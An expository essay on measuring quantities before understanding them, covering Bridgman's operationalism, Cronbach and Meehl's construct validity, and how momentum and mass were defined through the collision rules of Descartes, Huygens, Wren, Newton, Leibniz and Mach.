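# Measuring a Quantity Before Understanding It: Momentum, Temperature, Fitness and Intelligence

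## Operational definitions, theoretical constructs and the order of measuring and understanding

To measure something is to give it a number by a fixed procedure, such as laying a ruler along a table, reading a dial or counting the right answers on a test. Scientists have often measured things before they understood them. They had usable numbers for temperature, the motion of colliding bodies and mental ability before they agreed on what those numbers described. An agreed account came later for temperature and motion, but people are still arguing about mental ability. Measuring first raises a problem, because it seems that people who don't know what a thing is can hardly tell whether a procedure measures that thing or some other.

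The claim that a test "measures" something can mean at least three things. It may mean only that the number is repeatable, so that measuring the same object again gives about the same result. Psychologists call the degree of this agreement reliability. It may mean that the number helps predict something else. Or it may mean that the number tracks one real property, the one on the label, and how well it does so is called construct validity. The shoe sizes of children in a primary school, for example, are reliable because a second fitting gives nearly the same sizes. They also predict how well the children read, because older children have bigger feet and have had more years of lessons. Nobody would conclude that shoe size measures reading ability, but with less familiar quantities people do treat repeatability or successful prediction as proof of what the number stands for.

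### Bridgman and the measuring rod

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, avoided the problem by denying that there is anything to know about a quantity beyond the way people measure it. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this view partly to Bridgman's laboratory work, in which he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new measures with no old gauge to check them against. Einstein's special theory of relativity also influenced him. Physicists had always spoken of distant events as happening at the same time, and Einstein showed that the phrase had no fixed meaning until someone specified how to judge it.

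An operational definition fixes a term by the procedure for measuring it. Operationalism, the doctrine that grew out of Bridgman's book, goes further and holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it. In Bridgman's words, "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod on the ground, marks where its far end falls, moves the rod so that its near end meets the mark, and counts how many rod lengths fit. This is impractical for a large tract of land, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it through an instrument that measures angles, and calculates the other distances. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. Bridgman called the first kind of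 length "tactual" and the second "optical", and held that, strictly speaking, they are two concepts and should have two names. The distance to a star can only be measured optically.

The rule matters when two procedures give different answers. Bridgman's example is measuring the length of a moving street car. A passenger can climb aboard with a metre stick and measure the car as if it stood still. In Einstein's procedure, observers on the ground with synchronised clocks note where the two ends of the car are at one agreed instant, then measure the distance between those points. The results agree for a parked car, but Einstein's length shrinks as the car's speed increases (by far too little to notice in a street car), while the passenger's stays the same. Bridgman let scientists use a single name for what different procedures measured, as long as the procedures agreed wherever people could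 carry out both. He regarded this as a convenience that a more accurate experiment might some day end.

### Can a definition be wrong?

If length is defined as whatever a particular tape gives, the tape still gives the correct length after it has stretched in the rain. According to Chang's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Donald Gillies made the general point in 1972 that if a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is valid. Schlesinger's *Operationalism* (1967) credits L. J. Russell with a forerunner of this objection. Russell remarked in 1928 that scientists call some operations better than others, and that they can do so only by reference to something beyond the operations.

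Realists about measurement hold that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them. They argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, that laboratories work hard to reduce error, and error seems to be the gap between a reading and the true value. One answer is that nobody ever knows the true value, and in practice scientists can judge accuracy by how closely the results of different methods agree, given what they know about each method. This answer does not support Bridgman's 1927 doctrine, though, because it requires several methods of measuring one quantity, and Bridgman treated each method as defining a separate quantity.

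Bridgman died in 1961, before Gillies wrote, but he had already given up the strict version of operationalism. In 1938 he conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He came to accept "paper and pencil operations", meaning mathematics and logic, and required only that a concept connect with instruments at some point. Schlesinger records the resulting complaint that this form of operationalism added nothing to what scientists had always demanded. The complaint is largely fair. This form keeps the good habit of asking how anyone would measure a quantity, but it doesn't help in deciding when a procedure has gone wrong.

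Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that following the rule would multiply concepts without end. Each new instrument would bring a new concept, with one length for rods and another for light, one temperature for mercury and another for platinum wire. Hempel thought this would be unmanageable in practice and would defeat the purpose of science, which is to describe many phenomena with a few concepts and the laws that join them. Scientists regularly revise their measuring procedures as the laws improve, and a strict operationalist would have to say that each revision replaced the concept being measured.

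Bridgman already knew of this worry, because the physicist R. B. Lindsay had made a similar case in 1937. He accepted that two procedures may well measure the same aspect of the world, but thought this had to be demonstrated rather than assumed. He also doubted that nature was simple enough for the unified account his critics wanted. The street car example gives some support to both sides. The word "length" did cover two procedures with different results, as Bridgman's rule would lead one to expect. But relativity supplies formulas that convert one length into the other, as Bridgman himself noted, and Hempel thought the purpose of concepts was to find connections of that sort.

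### Hunger, anxiety and the network of laws

Psychologists took up operationalism more eagerly than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger was also a feeling, but he needed a way to control it in his experiments. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads such definitions as provisional tools. In a passage that Chang quotes, she describes scientists as "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts". They chose what to treat as observable signs of hunger, and could replace those signs later. On Feest's reading, Gillies's difficulty goes away because a definition of this kind can turn out to be a bad one, and research can start before anyone understands hunger.

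Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the same example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* to show how such a definition falls short. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent to it, because elapsed time does not measure how much energy the animal has used. For this theorist, hunger is a theoretical construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that gets its meaning from the theory or network of laws it is part of.

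Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what evidence a test needs before publication. They saw that a question about constructs arises when someone says that a test measures a trait and there is no accepted standard to compare it with. Some tests don't raise this question. An employer may give applicants a test with blocks because the scores predict something he cares about, even though he has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks.

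They imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. It might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at failing too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. It shows almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern, including the correlations near zero, and is stronger because the evidence comes from very different sources. Giving the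 same questionnaire five times would have shown only that X was reliable.

The example rests on Cronbach and Meehl's view that saying scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called this system of laws a nomological network. Its laws can connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with each other. A construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws in its network involve things people can observe. Their view also addresses the disagreement between Bridgman and Hempel over when two procedures measure the same thing. Two procedures do so if the laws tie both to the same construct, even where nobody can try both on one object. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room on this basis.

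On this view, understanding comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl remarked in 1955 that the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino. Psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was, because they had not found all the laws involving it, but they could still test measures of it in the meantime. Scientists therefore need to know something about a quantity before they can measure it, but their knowledge can be far from complete.

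The two psychologists also showed how to put rough limits on validity. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a proposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Since 0.40² = 0.16, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity. Since 0.60² = 0.36, a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity is 36%. That share is therefore somewhere between 36% and 84%. The range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than calling the test "valid", and further studies could narrow it.

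The scheme is weakest when a prediction fails, because the failure alone does not show whether the test measures the construct badly, the laws are wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. Other evidence narrows the choice in a dense network, but in a loose one the test's developer can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a developer who does so without finding a better theory is on the way to delusion. High reliability can also count against a test, if the theory holds that a trait changes from week to week and the score never does.

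In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have done the necessary validation work, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. He adds that without valid measures, even replicable results are uninformative.

Denny Borsboom, a theorist of psychological measurement, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition, which does not mention a network, rules out shoe size as a measure of reading ability, since learning to read does not make a child's feet grow. It also states more exactly what "measures one real property" ought to mean. It is less helpful for finding out whether a given test is valid, because investigators can seldom alter a mental attribute by itself and see whether the scores change. They will usually have to infer the cause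 from patterns of evidence much like the one around test X.

### The circle, and what the numbers allow

Measuring a new quantity involves a circularity that philosophers call the coordination problem. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains it with mass. Physicists need a reliable way of measuring mass to test a theory of mass, but they cannot tell whether a method is reliable without knowing how mass relates to force and motion, which the theory was supposed to establish.

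Operationalism avoids the circle by making the procedure correct by definition. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, appealed to convention in a more limited way. He argued that nobody can verify that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, because a force that distorted everything equally would be undetectable. Physicists therefore adopt it as a rule that the rod's length stays the same. Chang and another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, accept the circle and argue that it does no harm. Scientists begin with a rough concept and a crude procedure and repeatedly use each to correct the other, as they did with the thermometer. Tal gives the example of world time, where the designers of today's atomic time scale took care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical ones while greatly reducing the uncertainty.

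On this account, the evidence of progress is that theory and instruments fit together better after each round. A good fit is not proof, because several methods can share the same bias. The rounds also may not converge for every quantity. Tal doubts that they will for questionnaires about well-being, where deciding what to measure involves ethical judgements.

A sound measurement procedure does not settle which arithmetic on its numbers is meaningful. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but any other increasing numbers would give the same ranking, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Something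 at 60 degrees Celsius is therefore not twice as hot as something at 30, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which are not in a ratio of two to one. On a ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, zero means none of the quantity, so an object measured at 60 kilograms does have twice the mass of one measured at 30.

Test scores are easy to misread because a count of right answers has a zero and steps of one, like kilograms, but ten more right answers may reflect a large gain in ability at one end of a test and a small gain at the other. Joel Michell, a critic of mental testing, argues that test theorists have assumed that mental attributes are quantities without seriously trying to check. Borsboom and his colleague Mellenbergh reply that the theorists' statistical models do test the assumption, because people's answers can fail to fit the model. A good fit supports the assumption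 only indirectly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement points out.

Momentum is a useful comparison for intelligence because the people who first calculated with it also disagreed about what it was. But they had a check that mental testers lack. The total before a collision must equal the total after it, so a wrong definition produces a mismatch.

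## How momentum was found: Descartes, Huygens and Leibniz on colliding bodies

In Newtonian mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. Velocity includes direction, so motion to the right counts as positive and motion to the left as negative. Momentum is conserved, meaning that its total in an isolated system stays the same whatever happens inside it. Seventeenth-century philosophers reached this definition by correcting an earlier one, "quantity of motion", which left direction out. They did most of this work by studying head-on collisions between two hard balls.

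We can compare their answers using one collision, in which a body of mass 1, moving right at speed 4, strikes a body of mass 3 at rest. Nobody before Isaac Newton had the modern concept of mass, so the earlier writers would have spoken of size or weight.

### Descartes's sum

In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes held that God gave matter a certain amount of motion at the creation and, being constant, has kept that amount the same ever since. The amount is the sum of each body's size (roughly its volume) multiplied by its speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Physics* gives the example of a body of size 3 and speed 5 that collides with a body of size 2 and speed 4. The total is 15 + 8 = 23 before the collision and, by Descartes's principle, 23 afterwards, however the two bodies divide it. Direction doesn't count, so a ball that bounces straight back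 at its old speed has the same quantity of motion as before.

This made sense within Descartes's picture of the world. *The vis viva dispute* (Smith, 2006) explains that he thought empty space was impossible, so a moving piece of matter had to push the matter ahead of it, all the way round a closed circuit. If the circuit is a channel four times wider in one place than in another, the matter flows four times faster through the narrow part, so width times speed is the same everywhere.

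Descartes ran into trouble when he applied the principle to separate bodies. He gave seven rules for collisions between two perfectly solid bodies, and treated each collision as a contest between one body's force to keep moving and the other's force to resist. Under his fourth rule, which covers the collision above, a smaller body can never move a larger one at rest, however fast it comes, because the resting body resists a fast blow more than a slow one. The small body therefore bounces back at speed 4 and the large one stays at rest. Size times speed is 4 before and after the collision, as the principle requires.

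Descartes acknowledged that experience "often seems to contradict the rules". He argued that real bodies are never cut off from the matter around them and are seldom perfectly solid, which makes the outcome of a collision very difficult to calculate. This is a fair point, but he did not work out how much, or in which direction, these factors should change the outcome, so no observed collision could count against the rules.

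### The rules of 1668 and 1669

Christiaan Huygens was the son of a Dutch diplomat whose house Descartes had often visited. He worked out different rules in the 1650s, while in his twenties, and kept them to himself. On a visit to London in 1661 he met Christopher Wren and Lawrence Rooke, who had experimented on collisions but found no certain rule for them. They put some cases to him and he solved them on the spot. He wrote in a letter of 1669, reprinted in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVI. Percussion* (1929), that his answers agreed perfectly with their results.

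The Royal Society of London took up the question in 1668. John Wallis sent in rules for bodies that do not rebound at all. On 17 December, Wren presented rules for bodies that rebound perfectly. The Royal Society's *On the collision of bodies* records that he brought papers on the trials made years before, and that several members confirmed that they had watched them. Huygens's paper arrived early in 1669 and gave the same results as Wren's. The Society's journal printed Wallis's and Wren's rules without mentioning Huygens, so he published a summary of his own in Paris that March.

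Physicists now call a collision elastic if the bodies separate as fast as they approached. Under the rules of Huygens and Wren, the small body in the example bounces back at speed 2 and the large one moves off at speed 2. If the bodies stick together, as in Wallis's case, both move on at speed 1.

| | Velocities | Mass × speed | Momentum | Mass × speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
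| After, by Descartes's fourth rule | −4 and 0 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| After, if elastic | −2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| After, if they stick | 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Huygens ended his summary with four consequences, which Smith gives in English. One is that the quantity of motion of two bodies may grow or shrink when they collide, but the total is always the same if motion in the opposite direction is subtracted. In the elastic case, the undirected total doubles from 4 to 8, while the directed total stays at 4 (6 − 2). Huygens also found that for hard bodies, the sum of each body's size times the square of its speed is the same before and after the collision, here 16.

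Another consequence was that a body at rest picks up more motion if a body of intermediate size stands between it and the striker. The effect is greatest when the intermediate size is the geometric mean of the other two. In the example, the large body moves off at speed 2 when the small one hits it directly, and at about 2.14 when a body of mass 1.73 (the square root of 3) stands between them. Few people would have guessed this, which made it a good test of the theory. Huygens's last result, which he called an admirable law of nature, was that the common centre of gravity of any number of bodies moves at the same speed in the same straight line before and after they collide. He thought this was true of soft bodies as well as hard ones. In the example, the centre of gravity moves at speed 1 throughout, whether the bodies bounce or stick.

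The naturalist Francis Willughby doubted that the undirected total could double. In June 1669 Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, read out Willughby's letter without naming him. It worked through six collisions in which the new rules changed the total. The Royal Society's *Criticism of Wren's theory of motion* quotes the minutes, which record that Willughby thought this a paradox that only "irrefragable experiments" could support. Wren replied that he had foreseen the consequence, that it followed naturally from his theory, and that he and others had confirmed it by experiment. The Society thanked Willughby and asked to hear of any experiments that contradicted Wren's.

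### The man in the boat

Wren relied largely on trials, while Huygens derived his rules of collision from four assumptions. His derivation is in the paper he sent to London, which is included in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VI. Correspondance 1666-1669*. He assumed first that a body that meets no obstacle keeps moving at constant speed in a straight line, and second that two equal hard balls that meet at equal speeds bounce back at those speeds. His third assumption was that collisions follow the same rules aboard a smoothly moving boat as they do on land. The fourth was that it makes no difference who sets the balls moving, so long as the balls' motions relative to the observer are the same.

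Huygens imagined a man in a boat who holds two equal balls on threads and brings them together. Suppose each ball moves at speed 2 relative to the boat and bounces back at speed 2. If the boat is drifting to the right at speed 2, a man on the bank sees one ball come in at speed 4 and hit a ball at rest. The first ball then stops, and the other moves off at speed 4. Huygens had started from a symmetrical collision, whose outcome hardly anyone would dispute, and without a new experiment he derived the rule for a ball striking an equal ball at rest.

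The boat also refutes Descartes's fourth rule, that a small body can never move a larger one at rest. Suppose the man aboard swings a large ball at speed 4 into a small one that he holds still. Huygens assumed only that the large ball gives the small one some motion and loses some of its own, which Descartes's fifth rule already granted. Now suppose the boat travels at speed 4 in the opposite direction. From the bank, the large ball is at rest and the small one approaches it at speed 4. The collision slows the large ball relative to the boat, so its speed no longer cancels the boat's, and a man on the bank sees it move. A small body therefore does move a larger one at rest, however slowly it strikes. Descartes's two rules gave different outcomes for the same collision, seen by observers moving relative to each other.

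Huygens needed another assumption to find the exact speeds of unequal bodies. Van Holten (2025), in *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions*, reconstructs the steps from the full treatise, which appeared only in 1703, after Huygens's death. The assumption is that if one body comes out of a collision with its speed unchanged, so does the other. Let *w* be the large body's unknown final speed. Seen from a boat moving at half of *w*, the large body comes in at *w*/2 one way and leaves at *w*/2 the other way, so its speed is unchanged. The small body must then also have reversed direction and kept its speed, which means that, seen from the boat, the two bodies separate as fast as they approached. The same is true seen from the bank, because the boat's motion shifts both velocities by the same amount. In the example the bodies approached at 4, so they must separate at 4.

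Huygens then turned to falling bodies. Galileo had found that the height of a fall is proportional to the square of the speed it produces, and that the same speed will carry the body back up to that height. Huygens imagined that the small body got its speed from a fall, and that after the collision each body turned its speed back into height. Evangelista Torricelli, Galileo's protégé, had stated that two weights joined together cannot begin to move by themselves unless their common centre of gravity descends. Huygens extended this principle to argue that the centre of gravity of the colliding bodies cannot end up higher than it began. Since the collision could also run in reverse, the centre of gravity cannot end up lower either.

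In units that make height equal to speed squared, the small body starts at height 16 and the large one at 0. The large body has three times the mass of the small one, so their centre of gravity is at 16/4 = 4. After an elastic collision both bodies have speed 2 and can rise to height 4, so the centre of gravity can return to 4. Multiplying the height of the centre of gravity by the total mass gives the sum of mass times speed squared, which is 16 before and after the collision.

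Only two outcomes have the bodies separating at speed 4 and keep the sum of mass times speed squared at 16. In Huygens's, the bodies leave at −2 and 2, and in Descartes's, they leave at −4 and 0. The argument from falling bodies therefore does not rule out Descartes's answer by itself, but it does when the same collision is viewed from a moving boat. From a boat moving right at speed 1, the bodies come in at 3 and −1, and the sum is 9 + 3 = 12. In Descartes's outcome, they would leave at −5 and −1, for a sum of 25 + 3 = 28, and their centre of gravity could climb to more than twice its original height. In Huygens's outcome, they leave at −3 and 1, and the sum is still 12.

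A line of algebra gives the general reason. For an observer in a boat moving at speed *u*, each velocity *v* becomes *v* − *u*, and

Σ*m*(*v* − *u*)² = Σ*mv*² − 2*u*Σ*mv* + *u*²Σ*m*,

where Σ means "add up over all the bodies". The last term never changes, because the masses do not. If the sum on the left is to stay the same for observers in every boat, then Σ*mv*, with direction counted, has to stay the same too. Anyone who accepts that collisions look alike from all boats, and that the sum of squares survives them, is committed to the conservation of momentum. Oddly, as van Holten notes, Huygens did not state momentum conservation in the treatise itself, although he had listed it in 1669.

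### Newton's pendulums

Real balls are not perfectly hard, and they swing through air. Descartes had used such facts to excuse his rules, but Newton measured their effects. In *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1687), Newton derived momentum conservation from his laws of motion, chiefly the law that action and reaction are equal and opposite. He then described how he had tested it with two balls hanging side by side on ten-foot strings.

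The speed of a pendulum at its lowest point is proportional to the straight-line distance from there to the point of release, so Newton could compare speeds by measuring distances. To correct for air resistance, he first removed one ball and let the other swing out and back alone. It returned a little short of its starting point after four quarter-swings, so about a quarter of the shortfall came from a single descent. From this he worked out the slightly lower point from which the ball would have reached the same speed in a vacuum. He corrected the rise after the collision in the same way, then multiplied each body's mass by its corrected speed.

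The balls fell through arcs of 8, 12 or 16 feet, and Newton reported that the changes in the two motions were always equal and opposite to within 3 inches. He attributed the error to the difficulty of releasing both balls at the right moment and marking how high they rose, and to uneven density in the balls. In one of his examples, a ball with 12 parts of motion meets one with 6 parts coming the other way, and they rebound with 2 and 8 parts respectively. The directed total is 12 − 6 = 6 before and 8 − 2 = 6 after, whereas Descartes's total, which ignores direction, drops from 18 to 10.

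Newton expected someone to object that the rule presupposed perfectly hard or perfectly elastic bodies, "whereas no such bodies are to be found in nature". So he tried other materials. Balls of tightly packed wool separated at about 5/9 of the speed at which they had met, and this fraction was consistent enough for him to predict later collisions from the first ones. The fraction was about 15/16 for glass. Steel balls separated at almost full speed, and cork balls at slightly less.

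If the bodies in the example were wool, they would separate at about 2.2 instead of 4. The small one would bounce back at 0.67 and the large one would move off at 1.56. Total momentum would still be 4, but the sum of mass times speed squared would fall from 16 to about 7.7. Newton's trials supported conservation of momentum for every material he used, and showed that the sum of mass times speed squared is conserved only when the rebound is perfect.

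### Leibniz and the word "force"

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz nevertheless argued that the sum of squares was the important quantity. In a short paper of 1686 he attacked the followers of Descartes, who measured a moving body's "force" by its quantity of motion. He asked them to grant that a falling body acquires just the force needed to lift it back to its starting height, and that raising 1 pound by 4 feet takes the same force as raising 4 pounds by 1 foot.

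If both are true, a 1-pound body that has fallen 4 feet has the same force as a 4-pound body that has fallen 1 foot. But speed grows as the square root of the height fallen, so the light body arrives only twice as fast as the heavy one. With speeds of 2 and 1, their quantities of motion are 1 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4. These are unequal, so quantity of motion cannot measure force. Size times speed squared is the same for both bodies, since 1 × 2² = 4 and 4 × 1² = 4. Leibniz explicitly stated that formula only in 1695, when he named the quantity *vis viva*, Latin for "living force". Up to a factor of one half, it is what physicists now call kinetic energy.

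Huygens read the 1686 paper and was not persuaded. In private notes, published in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XIX. Mécanique théorique et physique 1666-1695* (1937), he complained that Leibniz assumed the conservation of motive force when it needed proof. He also proposed a different test of equal force, in which bodies of sizes 1 and 4 meet head-on at speeds 2 and 1. Leibniz says that their forces are equal, so one would expect neither to prevail and each to rebound at its original speed, but they don't. They do when the small body is four times as fast as the large one, so that size times speed is the same for both. Huygens asked why the forces should not be called equal in that case instead.

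Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different quantities. A steady push of one unit, meaning force in the modern Newtonian sense, stops the light body in 2 units of time and the heavy one in 4, in proportion to their momenta. But each body travels 2 units of distance before it stops, because their living forces are equal. Momentum determines how long a given push must act to stop a body, and living force determines the distance over which it must act. The question "Which body has more force?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which quantity they mean by "force".

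Historians often credit the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert with ending the quarrel in 1743 by dismissing it on these grounds as a mere dispute of words. Shimony, in *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy*, argues that this account misses Leibniz's aim. In unpublished essays from the 1690s, Leibniz accepted that directed momentum is conserved and called it "quantity of progress". He preferred living force for metaphysical reasons. Two bodies moving towards each other can have a total momentum of zero, and he did not think a quantity that can vanish while bodies are still moving could be the basic one. Contemporaries who read only his attacks on the Cartesians could hardly have known this.

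Part of the dispute was certainly about more than words. Soft bodies lose living force when they collide. In Leibniz's example, a body of mass 3 and speed 2 meets a body of mass 2 and speed 3, and both stop. Their living forces were 12 and 18 before the collision and are zero after it. Leibniz answered that the missing 30 had passed into the motion of the bodies' small parts, which nobody could see. He was broadly right, since the collision warms the bodies. But he couldn't show this in the 1690s, and his answer looks rather like Descartes's appeal to surrounding matter, or like the response of the test developer in Cronbach and Meehl who blames the theory when a prediction fails. Unlike those responses, Leibniz's claim specified an amount. The small parts had to gain exactly 30, and someone who found a way to measure their motion could check this.

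### Rules without causes

Many contemporaries felt that the new rules left out the main thing, an account of what matter is that would explain why colliding bodies behave as they do. Brading and Stan, in *How physics flew the philosophers' nest*, quote a letter of 1668 in which Oldenburg told Wallis that the Society was more interested in the "Physical causes of Motion" than in its mathematical rules. William Neile, a young mathematician, complained that Wren was "against finding a reason for the experiments of motion". Nicolas Malebranche, Leibniz and several of Newton's followers tried to supply such an account, but by the early eighteenth century no attempt had won general acceptance.

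People accepted and used the rules before they had a deeper explanation for them. In 1698 Malebranche, until then a defender of Descartes's principle, wrote to Leibniz that he could not reconcile it with experience and now believed that only motion in a given direction stays the same. The sum of squares was also useful beyond collisions. In 1673 Huygens had used the same reasoning about centres of gravity to calculate how a pendulum with several weights swings, a problem that had been open for decades. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Emmy Noether gave a deeper explanation of why momentum is conserved.

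The search for a conserved quantity therefore did lead to the useful definition of quantity of motion before anyone could explain why that quantity was conserved. Descartes was right to look for a total that collisions leave unchanged, and this made his mistake detectable, because a sum that ignores direction is 4 before the collision and 8 after. But Huygens started from theory rather than measurement. He reasoned from inertia, the relativity of motion and Torricelli's principle, and he expected his rules to hold before he had compared them with London's experiments. He lacked a theory of what matter is, but he knew enough about how speeds, heights and sizes are related to show that direction had to count.

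He also lacked a definition of mass, the other factor in the product. In his 1669 letter he told readers either to think of bodies made of the same material or to judge their size by weight. Judging by weight works because weight at any one place is proportional to mass, as Newton later confirmed with pendulums. But it does not define mass or show how to compare two masses without weighing them.

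## Mass defined by collisions: what is definition and what is law

Newton opened the *Principia* by defining mass as a body's quantity of matter, which he said arises from its density and volume together. Ernst Mach (1883), in *The Science of Mechanics*, granted that this idea came naturally to Newton, but objected that the definition was circular. Density is mass per unit volume, so finding a body's density requires knowing its mass. The idea also fails at the smallest scale. *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property* (2015) points out that a quantity of matter makes sense as a number of particles, but that one particle without parts cannot contain more matter than another. Yet the muon has about 207 times the electron's mass, and neither has any known parts.

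Many textbooks instead define mass by applying the same force to two bodies and comparing how quickly they speed up. This method runs into the coordination problem again. Zanchini and Barletta, in *A rigorous definition of mass in special relativity*, object that these books give no rule for telling when the same force is acting on two different bodies, and that any rigorous definition of force relies on mass.

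### Mach's ratio

In 1867, the Austrian physicist Mach found a way to define mass using only motions. According to Nielsen's *On the Concepts of Mass and Force*, the leading German physics journal rejected his paper, and a less prominent one printed it a year later. Mach wanted to work out which parts of mechanics came from experience, according to Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets*.

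Let two bodies, A and B, act on each other with nothing else disturbing them. Each changes the other's velocity, and the two changes have opposite directions. Mach defined the ratio of the masses as the inverse ratio of these changes, with the sign reversed:

*m*_B / *m*_A = −Δ*v*_A / Δ*v*_B,

where Δ*v* means the change in velocity. (Mach wrote of accelerations, but in a collision both bodies change velocity over the same stretch of time, so the ratio is the same.) Fry and Musielak (2012), in *Various representations of the quantity Newton called inertial mass*, credit the Frenchman Saint-Venant with a similar formula in 1845, which he took from the conservation of momentum.

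In the collision used earlier, a body moving at speed 4 hits a body at rest. If both are perfectly elastic, they leave at −2 and 2, so their velocities change by −6 and +2, and the second body has 3 times the mass of the first. If they stick together and move on at 1, the changes are −3 and +1. If they are made of Newton's wool, the changes are about −4.67 and +1.56. Each collision gives the same mass ratio of 3, without any weighing.

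Multiplying out the definition gives *m*_AΔ*v*_A + *m*_BΔ*v*_B = 0, so one body gains exactly the momentum that the other loses. This is the conservation of momentum, and for one pair of bodies in one collision it is true by definition. If the bodies had left at −2 and 3, the experimenter would have calculated a mass ratio of 2, and the total momentum would again have been 4 before and after. The only empirical fact here is that the two velocities change in opposite directions. Mach remarked that only experience shows that the changes are always opposed, and so that no mass comes out negative.

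Physicists could have drawn the line between definition and law elsewhere. Newton judged the masses of his pendulum balls by weight, so any single collision could have shown that momentum was not conserved. Mach accepted that mass could be defined by weight, but experiments would then have to show that the same ratio governs collisions. Under his own scheme, momentum is conserved in a single collision by definition, and the agreement between mass and weight is the experimental result. The two schemes describe the same facts but use different ones to define mass.

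### What experiment can still refute

The experimenter can choose the mass ratio of two bodies only once. If the first collision fixes it at 3, a second collision between the same bodies may give a different value. Mach called the mass ratio a convention, "expressly acknowledged as arbitrary", but held that we have to find out whether it is independent of the kind of interaction and of the order in which we combine the bodies.

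The ratio must still be 3 if the small body arrives at speed 40, if a spring pushes the bodies apart, or if they attract each other as magnets do. Newton had tried the magnetic case by floating a magnet and a piece of iron in separate vessels and letting them go. They came together and then stayed still, as they should if they had acquired equal and opposite momentum.

The mass ratios from collisions between different pairs must also agree with one another. If one experiment gives B twice the mass of A, and another gives C three times the mass of B, then C must have six times the mass of A, even if A and C have never collided. To test this, the experimenter can fire A at speed 7 into C at rest, so that they stick. If the ratio is 6, they move off together at speed 1, because the changes in velocity are then −6 and +1. If they moved off at 1.4 instead, the changes would be −5.6 and +1.4, and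 the ratio would be 4.

Each collision would then satisfy its own equation, with ratios of 2, 3 and 4, but no single set of masses would satisfy all three. With masses of 1, 2 and 6, the momentum in the last collision would rise from 7 to 9.8. With masses of 1, 2 and 4, momentum would not be conserved in the collision between B and C. Momentum would no longer be something a body carries from one collision to the next, and conservation would not be a general law, even though it held by definition for every pair.

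The number of tests grows quickly with the number of bodies. With ten bodies, one of them serving as the unit, there are nine masses to choose and 45 pairs to try. Nine collisions can fix the masses, which leaves 36 that could contradict them. *Physical Determination of the Action* (2013) makes the general point that axioms do not predict the ratio of two accelerations, so someone has to do the experiment.

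Masses must also add. If we glue B and C together, they must behave like a single body of mass 8. When A hits them at speed 9 and sticks, all three should move off at speed 1.

Mach gave a reason to expect that mass ratios would agree across pairs. He imagined three elastic balls on a smooth circular track, where A and B act on each other as equal masses, and so do B and C. A hits B and stops, B hits C and stops, and C comes round at A's original speed and hits A. If C acted on A as if it had twice A's mass, the rules for elastic collisions say that C would keep a third of its speed and A would leave at four thirds of it. The balls would then have more motion than they started with, and another lap would add more. (If C acted like the smaller mass, the balls would gain speed going round the other way.) Nobody has ever seen bodies gain motion from nothing. *Newton's Second Law* (2026) also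 uses the impossibility of perpetual motion, together with facts about gravity, to argue that force divided by acceleration is a fixed property of each body. Both arguments replace many separate tests with one very general fact, which is itself known from experience.

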